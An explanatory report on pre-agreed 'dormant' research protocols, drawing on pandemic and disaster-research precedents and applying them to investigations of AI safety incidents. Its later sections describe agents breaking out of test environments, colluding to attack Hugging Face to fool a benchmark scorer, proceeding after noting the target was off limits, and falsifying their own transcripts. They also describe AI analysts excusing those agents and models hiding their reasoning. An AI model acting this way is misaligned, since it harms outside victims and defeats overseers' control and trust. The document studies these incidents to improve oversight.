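# Dormant study protocols and pre-agreed plans for investigating AI safety incidents

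## What is a dormant study protocol, and what would one for an AI incident contain?

A dormant study protocol is a complete research plan that researchers write, and reviewers approve, before the event it concerns, and that stays unused until a defined event activates it. Medical researchers keep such plans for pandemics, and disaster researchers keep them for hurricanes and tornadoes. In Britain they are called "hibernated" studies. *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) describes a group of influenza projects that already had their permissions and were waiting for a pandemic to be declared. Eight of the nine were used for COVID-19, according to *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020). It is an open question whether the idea carries over to artificial intelligence, where the events would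 be serious incidents involving AI systems and surprising jumps in their capabilities.

The argument for planning early is that evidence can disappear before researchers have permission and funding to collect it. Disaster researchers call such evidence perishable data, a term that Peek, Tobin and colleagues (2021), in *Getting Interdisciplinary Teams into the Field*, use for information that changes or disappears as the days pass. For example, an engineer who wants to know why a building failed has to inspect it before crews clear the debris. Peek and colleagues cite a median of 39 days for a full ethics review at one American university. Funding can take even longer. After Hurricane Sandy, the US health department needed nearly a year to award its research grants, according to Miller, Yeskey and colleagues (2016) in *Integrating Health Research into Disaster Response*. Brittain, Meakin and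 colleagues (2015), in *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic*, planned to recruit 2,200 patients within a first pandemic wave of about six weeks, and a 39-day review would have left them about three days to do it.

The digital evidence from an AI incident is easy to copy but also easy to lose. Storage systems delete old logs on a schedule, developers replace one version of a model with the next, and shutting down a running system can erase its working state. The developer also has to decide within days whether to resume work, what to repair and whom to tell. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, estimates that a full inquiry into causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning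 and collaboration* (2026), on how OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came out 44 days after the last events it covered.

### Agents, transcripts and the two kinds of event

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). Ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding, passes the model's output to the tools and feeds the results back. The transcript is the stored record of the instructions, reasoning, actions and results from one such run.

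A transcript's chain of thought is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. It is often the best clue to why an agent did something. METR (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks. But the text may leave out some of what drives the behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. An investigator should therefore test the explanation in a chain of thought, and treat the absence of suspicious reasoning as only weak evidence that the model did not misbehave.

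Suppose a developer is testing how well a new model can break into computers. The model works inside a closed practice network, and its task is to fetch a file from a practice server. On Friday night it finds a way out to the internet, logs in to a real company's server and copies some files. An engineer notices on Monday morning. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three real incidents much like this invented one.

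An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm, came close to causing it, or seriously violated its developer's intent. The definition is deliberately wide, because a plan that has to start quickly needs a test that people can apply quickly. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, limits "incident" to events that lead to harms on a list, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or damage to property, and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to one. Lawyers using the OECD's definition might argue for weeks over whether the copied files amount to a harm. The wider definition lets people count the break-in as an incident on Monday morning, before anyone has assessed the damage.

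A capability jump is a different sort of event, in which AI systems' abilities rise clearly more than earlier trends predicted. Suppose earlier models solved one in ten of the developer's practice networks and the new one solves nine in ten without leaving them. Nothing has gone wrong, and there is no victim to complain. Investigators would need to explain the higher success rate, and the evidence worth saving includes the older results and forecasts that make it surprising.

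### Response, reporting, investigation and research

Once the engineer raises the alarm, four kinds of work begin, and people easily confuse them. Incident response means stopping the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes it as containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident in real time, mostly under the developer's own technical, legal and security teams. In the example, those teams cut the agent's connection and warn the company. Incident reporting means telling an authority that an event of a defined kind has happened. An investigation establishes what happened in this case and why. Research looks beyond this case to find out how often other agents would do the same, and under which conditions.

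A dormant protocol serves investigation and research and should not slow down the response, which is a real danger. Miller and colleagues report that emergency managers may expect researchers to get in the way, need help themselves and use up scarce resources. The conflict is sharper with AI agents, because the quickest way to stop an agent may also destroy evidence about it. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a small practitioner site, suggests an order of escalation: revoke the agent's credentials, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and kill the process only as a last resort. The site carries little authority and its playbook is a first draft, but the order makes sense because a suspended session can still be copied. Investigators can use the protocol to ask responders to prefer suspension where it is as safe as killing the process. Where it is less safe,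 responders should kill the process, and investigators will have to work without the lost evidence.

Developers should be able to report an incident before its causes have been analyzed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis of causes will produce premature and unreliable reports. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a sequence that avoids this. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours, the agency coordinates containment if necessary, and only then the agency uses its powers of access to look for the cause. The developer's first report can therefore state that an agent entered an outside server without explaining why.

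### The parts of a protocol

The first component is the *activation trigger*, the observable condition that starts the protocol, together with the person or body entitled to declare that the condition holds. In the example, the protocol might start when the developer's head of security declares that an agent under test has sent a command to any machine outside the test network. Ortega offers a more general rule. Before releasing a model, the developer would write out an argument that it does not threaten national security, and any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. This rule is attractive because the developer has already committed to the claims. However, Ortega's regime covers only publicly deployed systems, so an agent still in testing would fall outside it unless governments extended the rule.

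Specifying who can activate the protocol matters even more for capability jumps. METR used extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Unless someone has the authority to decide that a plausible crossing is enough to activate the protocol, it will go unused while people discuss the evidence.

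The protocol would next set out the *questions* to investigate. METR's list, as reported by The Decoder, includes which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards switched on, and how the agent's reasoning developed. It also includes whether the agent deceived anyone, whether it would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups, which help turn such questions into competing explanations. Training may have rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any route (a system factor). Someone may have misconfigured the practice network, or the instructions may not have mentioned its boundary (contextual factors). The agent may have mistaken the company's server for part of the exercise, which Ezell and colleagues would class as a cognitive error. These explanations can all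 be true together.

The questions determine the *data to be secured*. Ezell and colleagues list activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. For the break-in, this means the full transcript, the exact model version, the scaffolding, the network settings and the company's server logs. The protocol should say who copies each item and where the copy goes. The company's logs are harder to secure because the company has not signed any agreement.

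The *study design* specifies how investigators will choose between the explanations. A bad action is not enough to settle this, since a model may have done it for benign reasons. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on telling benign explanations from misalignment, found benign explanations in most of the published cases that somebody had investigated in depth.

Model forensics is the experimental study of why a model took a particular action, especially whether it was a mistake or a knowing violation. Its basic tool is resampling, which means rerunning the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript to see how often it acts the same way. A counterfactual edit changes one piece of evidence in the transcript before the reruns to test whether that evidence affects the behaviour.

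Suppose the agent enters the company's server in 60 of 100 reruns. The investigators then add a notice to the login page saying that the server belongs to an outside business, and run the agent another 100 times. If the count drops to 5, the agent probably had not identified whose server it was. If the count is 57, the difference could easily be chance, and being told who owns the server does not seem to restrain the agent. Such an explicit notice could also lead the agent to treat the run as a test, so a careful design would try several wordings.

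The *analysis plan* specifies in advance how many reruns to do, which edits to make, and how large a drop counts as evidence of a mistake. Recording hypotheses and analysis choices before seeing the data is called preregistration. It matters here because the developer would much prefer a finding of "mistake", while some critics would prefer the opposite.

*Roles* each need a named person and a deputy. Simpson, Beever and colleagues report that when the team behind the British steroid trial rehearsed its activation, they found that the trial needed deputies, including one for the chief investigator. An AI protocol would name who preserves the transcripts, who reruns the model and who talks to the affected company. It would also specify which of these people are allowed to work for the developer.

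A template is most useful for obtaining *permissions*. It is a reusable part of a protocol, such as a data form or a list of questions, with blanks for the facts of the case. Peek and colleagues wrote a core protocol with placeholder text for the location, the number of participants and the specific research questions. Their university's ethics board approved it and agreed to rule on amendments for a particular disaster within 48 hours. For an AI incident, an ethics board might have to review interviews with staff, but most of the permissions would come from the developer. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview employees and search the training data. A company can agree to the terms of such access before it knows which of its models will be involved in an incident.

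The last part of the protocol is the *publication rules*, which cover what investigators may publish, when, and who sees it first. The central term is the redaction right, a company's contractual power to remove information from an outside investigator's published report. In METR's review of the Anthropic report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This compromise is workable because readers at least learn where information is missing. It is also much easier to negotiate before an incident gives the company something to hide.

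### Monday morning, with a plan and without one

Without a plan, an outside investigator may first hear of the break-in from a news story. She has no contract with the developer and no right to see anything. Public incident databases will not help much because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, they usually leave out sensitive material such as chains of thought. She can write to the company, draft some questions and look for funding. The company's engineers may already have wiped the test machines, understandably, to remove the agent. Lawyers on both sides then start on a confidentiality agreement while the developer decides what to fix.

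With a plan, the head of security declares that the trigger has been met, and the same engineers know which files to copy as they contain the agent. The investigator or her deputy fills in the template and sends any amendment to the ethics board. She signs in under an existing agreement. By the evening she might have the transcript, a hold on deleting that version of the model, and answers to the narrow questions of which model, machines and safeguards were involved, and when. METR suggests that narrower initial investigations of this sort could give the public basic facts sooner. The reruns can start once she confirms she has the right version of the model, but finding out why the agent acted as it did will still take weeks.

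The plan doesn't preserve any data between Friday, when the agent acted, and Monday, when someone first noticed. Data from that weekend survives only if the developer's systems keep it by default. Real gaps can be longer. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

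## Did dormant protocols work in medicine and disaster research?

The clearest test of dormant protocols was COVID-19 in Britain, where most of the plans worked. There is less evidence from American disaster research. One protocol there had provisional approval, ready-made forms and a library of questionnaires, but the agency that wrote it withdrew its own study without enrolling anyone.

### Nine British studies on standby

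In 2009 the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which funds research in the British health service, quickly funded studies of the swine flu pandemic. Some still finished too late to have much effect on patients' care, according to Simpson and colleagues (2019). A survey funded in 2008 appeared within weeks of the first two British cases. NIHR therefore paid in 2012 for a set of studies to be ready for the next pandemic. The research teams obtained permissions, arranged data collection and ran pilots where they could.

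Keeping the hibernated studies ready took continued work. Hospital administrators regularly tried to close them, because their systems had no category for a study that was open but collecting no data. One study, designed to help family doctors decide whom to send to hospital, ran on record software that practices were gradually abandoning, so the team had to add a second system. In 2018 NIHR tested the portfolio, and the teams were asked to adapt their projects to new infections other than influenza. That request may explain some of the flexibility they showed two years later.

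Simpson and colleagues described how each study had fared in their 2020 letter, which has patient numbers up to 31 March.

| Study | Original purpose | Change for COVID-19 | Position in spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FluTEST | Telephone survey of public knowledge and behaviour | No substantial change | First to start |
| UKOSS | Records of pregnant women in hospital with influenza | New infection, same study | Under way |
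| ISARIC protocol | Records and samples from hospital patients with a new infection | New pathogen named | More than 3,250 patients |
| RTM | Computer model of an influenza epidemic | Model adapted to the new virus | Already in use for seasonal influenza |
| FLU-CATs | Tools for family doctors deciding on referral | Possible COVID-19 cases and telephone consultations added | Under way |
| PAINTED | Sorting of influenza patients in emergency departments | Renamed; widened to all pandemic respiratory infections and to ambulance crews | Under way after a fast review |
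| EAVE | Effects of vaccines and antivirals, from linked patient records | More patients, new datasets, new questions | Waiting for ethics and privacy permissions |
| ASAP | Trial of a steroid in hospital patients | Became one arm of a new trial, RECOVERY | First patient within two weeks of the pandemic declaration |
| PIPS | Blood samples from a national household survey | None | Never started |

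Their speed is hard to compare because Simpson and colleagues give no starting date for most of them. Redesign clearly added work for the EAVE team, which had permission to study vaccines and antivirals but now wanted to study the natural course of a new disease and whatever drugs doctors were trying. The change required a substantial amendment and another round of review. *Early Pandemic Evaluation and Enhanced Surveillance of COVID-19 (EAVE II)* (Simpson, Robertson and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the new protocol, is dated 21 June, though journal publication usually lags behind the work.

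The investigators for the dormant steroid trial had planned to compare low-dose dexamethasone with a placebo in more than 40 hospitals. The comparison went ahead as part of RECOVERY, a larger British trial of several COVID-19 treatments, rather than as a separate trial. RECOVERY later found that dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

PIPS failed because social distancing stopped fieldwork for the Health Survey for England, which collects its data from households. The team had planned to add questions and blood samples to that survey. The failure had nothing to do with influenza. The 2019 paper had already pointed out that PIPS, a study intended only for pandemics, depended on the survey continuing during one.

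The headline figure of eight out of nine is open to question. The 2019 paper lists only eight studies, as does the Asthma UK Centre for Applied Research's 2019 announcement, *'Hibernating' research studies on standby to tackle next flu pandemic*. The paper's list omits the ISARIC protocol, and without it the figure is seven out of eight. More importantly, the study leaders did the counting themselves, and they called the model "optimal" when most of the studies had only just started.

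### A protocol with the disease left blank

The Clinical Characterisation Protocol has the best-documented results. The International Severe Acute Respiratory and emerging Infection Consortium (ISARIC), a research network, developed it with the World Health Organization (WHO). The first version dates from 2012 and covers any emerging or re-emerging pathogen of public health interest, rather than influenza specifically, according to *Long Covid in adults discharged from UK hospitals after Covid-19*, a later study that used the protocol.

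The protocol sets out how to record the illness of people in hospital without specifying the disease. Staff could enrol anyone with proven infection, or a high likelihood of infection, by a pathogen that the health authorities would name. For this outbreak, Public Health England named the new coronavirus. Docherty, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19*, explain that the protocol includes "high likelihood" because planners can't count on having a test for an unknown pathogen. A test did exist for the coronavirus, and trainers told staff to enrol only patients who had tested positive. The looser wording did no harm, and it would have let the study proceed if the test had come late.

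The protocol also divides data collection into tiers. At tier 0, staff copy information from a patient's routine records onto a standard form. This needed no consent in England and Wales, and a Scottish panel waived the requirement. Tiers 1 and 2 add biological samples for research, which require consent from the patient or a representative. A hospital with no staff to spare could still contribute by collecting only tier 0 data.

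The British ISARIC team activated the protocol on 17 January 2020, two weeks before the first confirmed British case and nearly eight weeks before WHO declared a pandemic on 11 March. On paper, the influenza studies were to start only after such a declaration. If the ISARIC team had used the same trigger, it would have missed all of February.

Between 6 February and 19 April, 2,468 nurses, administrators and medical students enrolled 20,133 patients at 208 hospitals. This was 34% of all COVID-19 admissions in England, Wales and Scotland. The investigators sent regular reports to the government's scientific advisers during the first wave. They found that obesity raised the risk of dying in hospital, which earlier data from China had not highlighted.

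The data had large gaps. For example, Docherty and colleagues knew the smoking status of only 14,184 of their 20,133 patients. They attributed the gaps to patients still being in hospital, and to research staff being ill or having gone to work on the wards. They had no data on the two-thirds of patients who weren't enrolled, so they couldn't tell whether the enrolled third was typical. They suspected that it contained the sickest patients.

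Some of the permissions were new too. The ethics reference numbers in *Obesity, chronic disease, age, and in-hospital mortality in patients with covid-19* begin with 13 for England and 20 for Scotland, which suggests the Scottish committee did not approve the study until 2020.

### A trial that was already running

REMAP-CAP's designers were also responding to the 2009 pandemic, but they built a trial that continuously studies ordinary severe pneumonia and has a pandemic mode. They began the design in 2014 and registered the trial in April 2016, according to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a history of such designs.

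REMAP-CAP is a platform trial: investigators test many treatments under one protocol and can add or drop them as they go. Each family of treatments forms a "domain", and a patient in intensive care can enter several domains at once. Within each domain, a computer assigns treatments at random, shifting the odds towards those that are working better as results come in. The statistical model also groups patients by the germ that infected them, as *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* explains, so a new virus can be added as another group.

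The trial's planners also tried to reduce its need for research staff. *Arguing for Adaptive Clinical Trials in Sepsis*, which predates COVID-19, describes a doctor ordering treatment through the hospital's electronic records system and choosing there to have the patient randomised. Recruitment could then continue at night, when research nurses have gone home.

When COVID-19 arrived, the investigators switched on the pandemic mode. *Operationalisation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 trials* reports that the number of sites grew five-fold after March 2020. The investigators later reported results for steroids, antivirals, anticoagulants, convalescent plasma and other treatments, according to *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19*.

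A running trial has advantages over a dormant one because the staff know the procedures, software problems show up in normal use, and no administrator tries to close the study for inactivity. Two of the British teams had moved towards this approach. FLU-CATs ran in a few practices every winter, and the epidemic modellers practised on seasonal influenza. But a running trial needs permanent funding and a steady supply of ordinary cases. Intensive care units see severe pneumonia all the time, while tsunamis are too rare for regular practice. The AI equivalent would be a team that routinely analyses minor incidents and uses the same methods when a major one happens.

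Hospitals that joined late got less of this benefit. *Implementation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 (REMAP-COVID) trial* (Huang, McVerry and colleagues, 2021) describes the opening of the first American site. The protocol already existed, but during the pandemic staff at the site still had to engage the hospital's leaders, build the trial into local care, arrange remote consent, satisfy regulators and fit in with other COVID-19 studies.

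### The American disaster protocols

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began its Disaster Research Response programme in September 2013. Miller and colleagues report that staff built the programme's library by searching more than 10,000 articles for questionnaires and other instruments that disaster researchers had used. By 2016 the programme's website offered over 200 of these instruments, with notes on length, language, reading level and past use in disasters.

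The other main part was a generic protocol called RAPIDD, short for Rapid Acquisition of Pre- and Post-Incident Disaster Data. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of NIH, wrote it to study police officers, firefighters, clean-up crews and other disaster workers. Researchers would register them just before or just after they went in, collect health data and samples, and follow them for years. The protocol drew partly on an earlier study of more than 32,000 people who cleaned up after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The institute's ethics board gave provisional approval in May 2015.

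The protocol itself, NIEHS's *Rapid Acquisition of Pre- and Post-Incident Disaster Data Study* (2015), describes how investigators would activate it. They fill in a checklist with the type of disaster, the reason for going, the place, the number of participants, the procedures and the health outcomes of interest. They submit this as an amendment, and the board reviews only what is new. The registry form comes in versions of 27, 81 and 148 questions, and the shortest mainly collects contact details when there is no time for more. In a worked example, a hurricane hits Wilmington, North Carolina, and the investigators choose the 81-question form and plan to enrol 100 workers over two months.

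According to a warning on the cover page, nobody at the institute had tested or implemented the protocol, and it seems that nobody there ever ran this version. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Rapid Acquisition of Pre- and Post-Incident Disaster Data*, a copy of the study's entry in the US trial registry, lists the study as withdrawn with no participants. It was withdrawn because the institute was developing a new protocol that would work better in disasters and reach further, according to another copy of the entry, also titled *Rapid Acquisition of Pre- and Post-Incident Disaster Data*.

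RAPIDD had more success as a template for others. NIEHS's *Disaster Research Protocols* names the University of Texas Medical Branch, Oregon State and Texas A&M as universities that adapted it. It also describes a 2023 online tool that assembles a custom protocol from nearly 500 publicly available materials. Adapting the protocol still took time. The University of Texas Medical Branch's version is dated 8 April 2016, and its ethics board approved it about three months later, on 14 July, even though another board had already examined the protocol (Wolf, 2016, *Initial Study Approval*). The approval lasted 12 months and then needed renewing, whether or not a disaster had happened.

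Peek and colleagues first tested their core protocol in July 2016 in Joplin, Missouri, five years after the tornado there, and the ethics board approved their amendment in four days. They then used the protocol after a new disaster, Hurricane Matthew, which made landfall on 8 October 2016 and flooded Lumberton, North Carolina. The team submitted its amendment on 16 November, received approval on 23 November and began fieldwork on 27 November.

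The ethics review took one week, but the team reached the field 50 days after landfall. The researchers submitted the amendment on day 39, after reading news articles and government reports to adapt the plan to Lumberton. Social scientists can often start later than engineers, so the delay may have done little harm, but it shows that pre-approval removes only one source of delay.

After Hurricane Harvey hit Houston in 2017, another group wrote its protocols from scratch, obtained ethics approval and was in the field within 30 days, according to the grant abstract *Environmental Health Outcomes Research Among Hurricane Harvey Survivors*. That was faster than the Lumberton team, which had an approved plan. Comparing two different studies of two different storms gives only weak evidence, but it suggests that local contacts can make up for a missing plan. *Responding to Natural and Industrial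 Disasters* describes how researchers in Houston found the worst-hit neighbourhoods through religious leaders and the partners of an existing community project.

### What survived the surprise

The generic parts of the British portfolio mostly remained usable when an unexpected disease arrived, but the parts tied to influenza needed rework. A survey about hand-washing and trust in official advice works for almost any infection, as does a register of pregnant women in hospital, which researchers had already used for Zika. The EAVE team had built its study around influenza vaccines and antivirals, so it had to go back for permission. An AI protocol written only for an agent that copies itself to an outside server would have the same problem if the incident were instead a falsified safety test.

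COVID-19 was also fairly close to what the influenza plans had anticipated. It was another respiratory disease, and patients went to the family doctors and emergency departments that those plans already covered. How far the lesson applies to AI incidents depends on whether they resemble one another as closely as COVID-19 and influenza do.

Generic protocols also have drawbacks. Researchers could use the ISARIC protocol to learn who was dying, but not which drug would save them. That required naming a drug and a dose, as the steroid trial's planners had done years earlier. RAPIDD left the sample size, exposures and outcomes open so that it would fit any disaster, but investigators then had to make many decisions after a disaster had struck, when they were hardest to make. REMAP-CAP is the best compromise of the group. Its shared core stays fixed, and investigators can add specific questions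 later as separate domains.

PIPS also depended on the household survey, so even a fully generic version would have stopped when the survey did. A protocol for AI incidents that relies entirely on the developer's own monitoring system has the same flaw, because the incident may involve that system.

### How much of the speed came from the plans?

Nobody ran a controlled comparison, but Britain's emergency funding for new COVID-19 research gives a rough benchmark. The first call opened on 4 February 2020 and closed on 13 February, and reviewers assessed the 58 applications on 2 March, according to *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*. This was very fast for research funding, but by then the ISARIC protocol had been active for more than six weeks, and a newly funded team would still have needed contracts, forms and approvals.

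Few patients enrolled in those weeks. Docherty and colleagues enrolled their first 101 during the containment phase that ended on 10 March, and the other 20,000 or so later, when a quick new study could also have been running. The dormant plan's distinctive contribution was therefore early information, when doctors knew least about the disease.

The later numbers depended much more on staff and hospitals. The government strongly encouraged every hospital to take part in COVID-19 research and diverted NIHR resources to it, according to *The legacy of the COVID-19 pandemic on critical care research*. It also gave priority studies a fast route through local approvals. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* cites a group of European researchers who attribute part of RECOVERY's success to that single national process. NIHR had created the category of urgent public health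 research after 2009, so this was also advance preparation, but of an institution rather than a study. MRC (2021), a report by Britain's Medical Research Council on its own response, credits expertise and infrastructure built up over decades of funding. The ISARIC patients were enrolled by 2,468 people, which supports that explanation, although a funder would naturally favour it.

Docherty and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that nobody could design, approve and open a study like theirs at the start of a pandemic in time to inform care. RECOVERY was a new trial and recruited its first patient within two weeks of the pandemic declaration, although it could borrow the steroid plan from a dormant trial. Ethics review can also be quick without pre-approval. During the Ebola outbreak, a WHO committee used templates to review protocols within six days of submission, according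 to *Human Research Protections during Emergencies*.

The British plans saved weeks at the start because hospitals, research nurses and a national funder were ready to carry them out. AI incident research has nothing on that scale yet, so its planners should probably spend as much effort on securing trained investigators and standing access to developers' systems as on writing protocols.

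## What happened when AI incidents were investigated without an agreed plan?

In the summer of 2026, three organisations investigated serious AI incidents without an agreed plan. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's models got into outside companies' systems, and agents being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people online. Each organisation published an account within weeks. But OpenAI's outside investigators had to revise their account heavily as more data arrived, Anthropic withdrew its explanation of what its models had believed, and AISI disclosed its incident before settling what an outside reviewer would examine.

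### OpenAI: the terms

OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone. According to the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through shared software, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

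The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agent was responsible, according to an oversight letter from the office of US Representative Casar. OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed terms for an outside investigation on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended and eight days after OpenAI's admission. The investigators started work at OpenAI's offices that evening, which suggests that they were ready before the terms were agreed.

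They did have a rough template. On 28 July, one day before the agreement, METR had published a general proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. Six of the seven questions in the agreement closely resemble questions in the proposal:

- Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
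- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, since ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. The parties excluded three questions from METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

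OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, which ran from 26 June, when a model first gained administrator access to the shared software, to 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. That period is sensible for studying one attack, but OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. A study of how the company lost control of its agents would need to cover those weeks as well.

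Finally, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an outline of the scope and terms of METR and Redwood's work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained. At the top of the published report, the investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers can't check this statement, but including it is much better than leaving deletions unmarked.

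### OpenAI: the data

Two METR employees and one Redwood employee carried out the investigation. They had planned two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had more data and computing capacity on each visit.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Tokens the investigators could process per minute | What they could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, about 285 by the end | 40 million | No confident conclusions |
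| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | Main types of message, and how agents reasoned about ethics; unsure how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | Order of events, large joint projects, and falsified records |

The first two drafts were based on a minority of the evidence. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find who wrote only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated this with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

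OpenAI had not chosen that 30% at random either. It had searched for signs of particular steps in the break-in, so agents that did something unexpected were less likely to be included. For the third visit, it searched instead for every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board. The investigators got far better results with this simpler rule when they repeated their test, tracing 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely author.

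The investigators had asked for broader data much earlier, in a detailed proposal they sent to OpenAI on 3 August. They said they could go ahead without the extra data if speed mattered more, as long as they could describe the limitation. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because it expected the full request to take substantially longer. On the third visit, 12 days after the proposal, it supplied a narrower but nearly complete set. If the two sides had agreed on a selection rule before the incident, OpenAI's engineers could have started collecting the right transcripts in July.

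The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier scan for deception had missed this, and they found it by following up the results and writing a new scan for tampering. They also found that a name that kept appearing in the messages, which had looked like the title of a project phase, usually belonged to an agent that was handing out work to the others. The earlier drafts gave a much vaguer picture of how the agents organised themselves and did not warn readers that some of the records were false.

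At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified entries. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and none hid a major action. They could not rule out better-concealed cases, especially as their scan had missed at least one falsification they knew about. The message board may also have been altered. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and by 19 July agents had obtained permissions that probably let them edit or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but they did not have the transcripts from those last days.

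Each transcript also gave only approximate start and end times, with no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. Hundreds of agents were passing instructions to one another, so without timestamps it was difficult to tell which had influenced which. The investigators found moments when an agent had happened to see the current time, and estimated the times in between. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times so that the investigators could check the method, which was accurate in most cases. But they had to develop it during a two-day visit, when they could have been studying the agents.

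The investigators also could not question the main model. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it meant nobody outside could rerun the model with altered evidence to test why it had acted. The investigators had to rely on what the agents wrote and did. Luckily, this incident was less ambiguous than most, because many agents wrote plainly that Hugging Face was out of bounds and then carried on.

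### OpenAI: AI systems as analysts

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens. A transcript of five million tokens would be nearly four million words and take one person about six weeks to read full time. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Over six days, the investigation used roughly $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR took no other payment.

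The limits on processing speed mattered because the investigators wanted to scan the whole collection repeatedly, each time for a different behaviour. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one scan of 1,300 transcripts would take nearly three hours at the first limit, and the 12 scans the investigators eventually ran would take more than 32 hours. At the final limit, all 12 would take a little over three hours. OpenAI raised the limit when the investigators asked, but only from the second visit.

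The AI analysts were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from its fellow agents. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, said that the AI analysis was "often missing key details, wrong" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*).

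GPT-5.6 Sol might also have lied to the investigators about the evidence it reviewed, since it had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They saw no sign that it did, but doubted that they would have noticed. An agreed plan could have specified a second model, from a different developer, to check the most important findings. It would also have allowed time to read the AI analysts' output, which ran to well over a thousand pages. The investigators had no time to read and use much of the output of several scans, including the final one for evasion of security checks.

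### Was the investigation independent?

Many commentators thought OpenAI had too much control. Kahn lists their questions, including why the outsiders had only six days on site, could not study the agents' earlier escape from the test environment, and had no access to the main model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that people would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which broke the news of a Senate inquiry into the breach, describes the outside investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. It also quotes Senator Josh Hawley's complaint that OpenAI "redacted many important details" in its own report.

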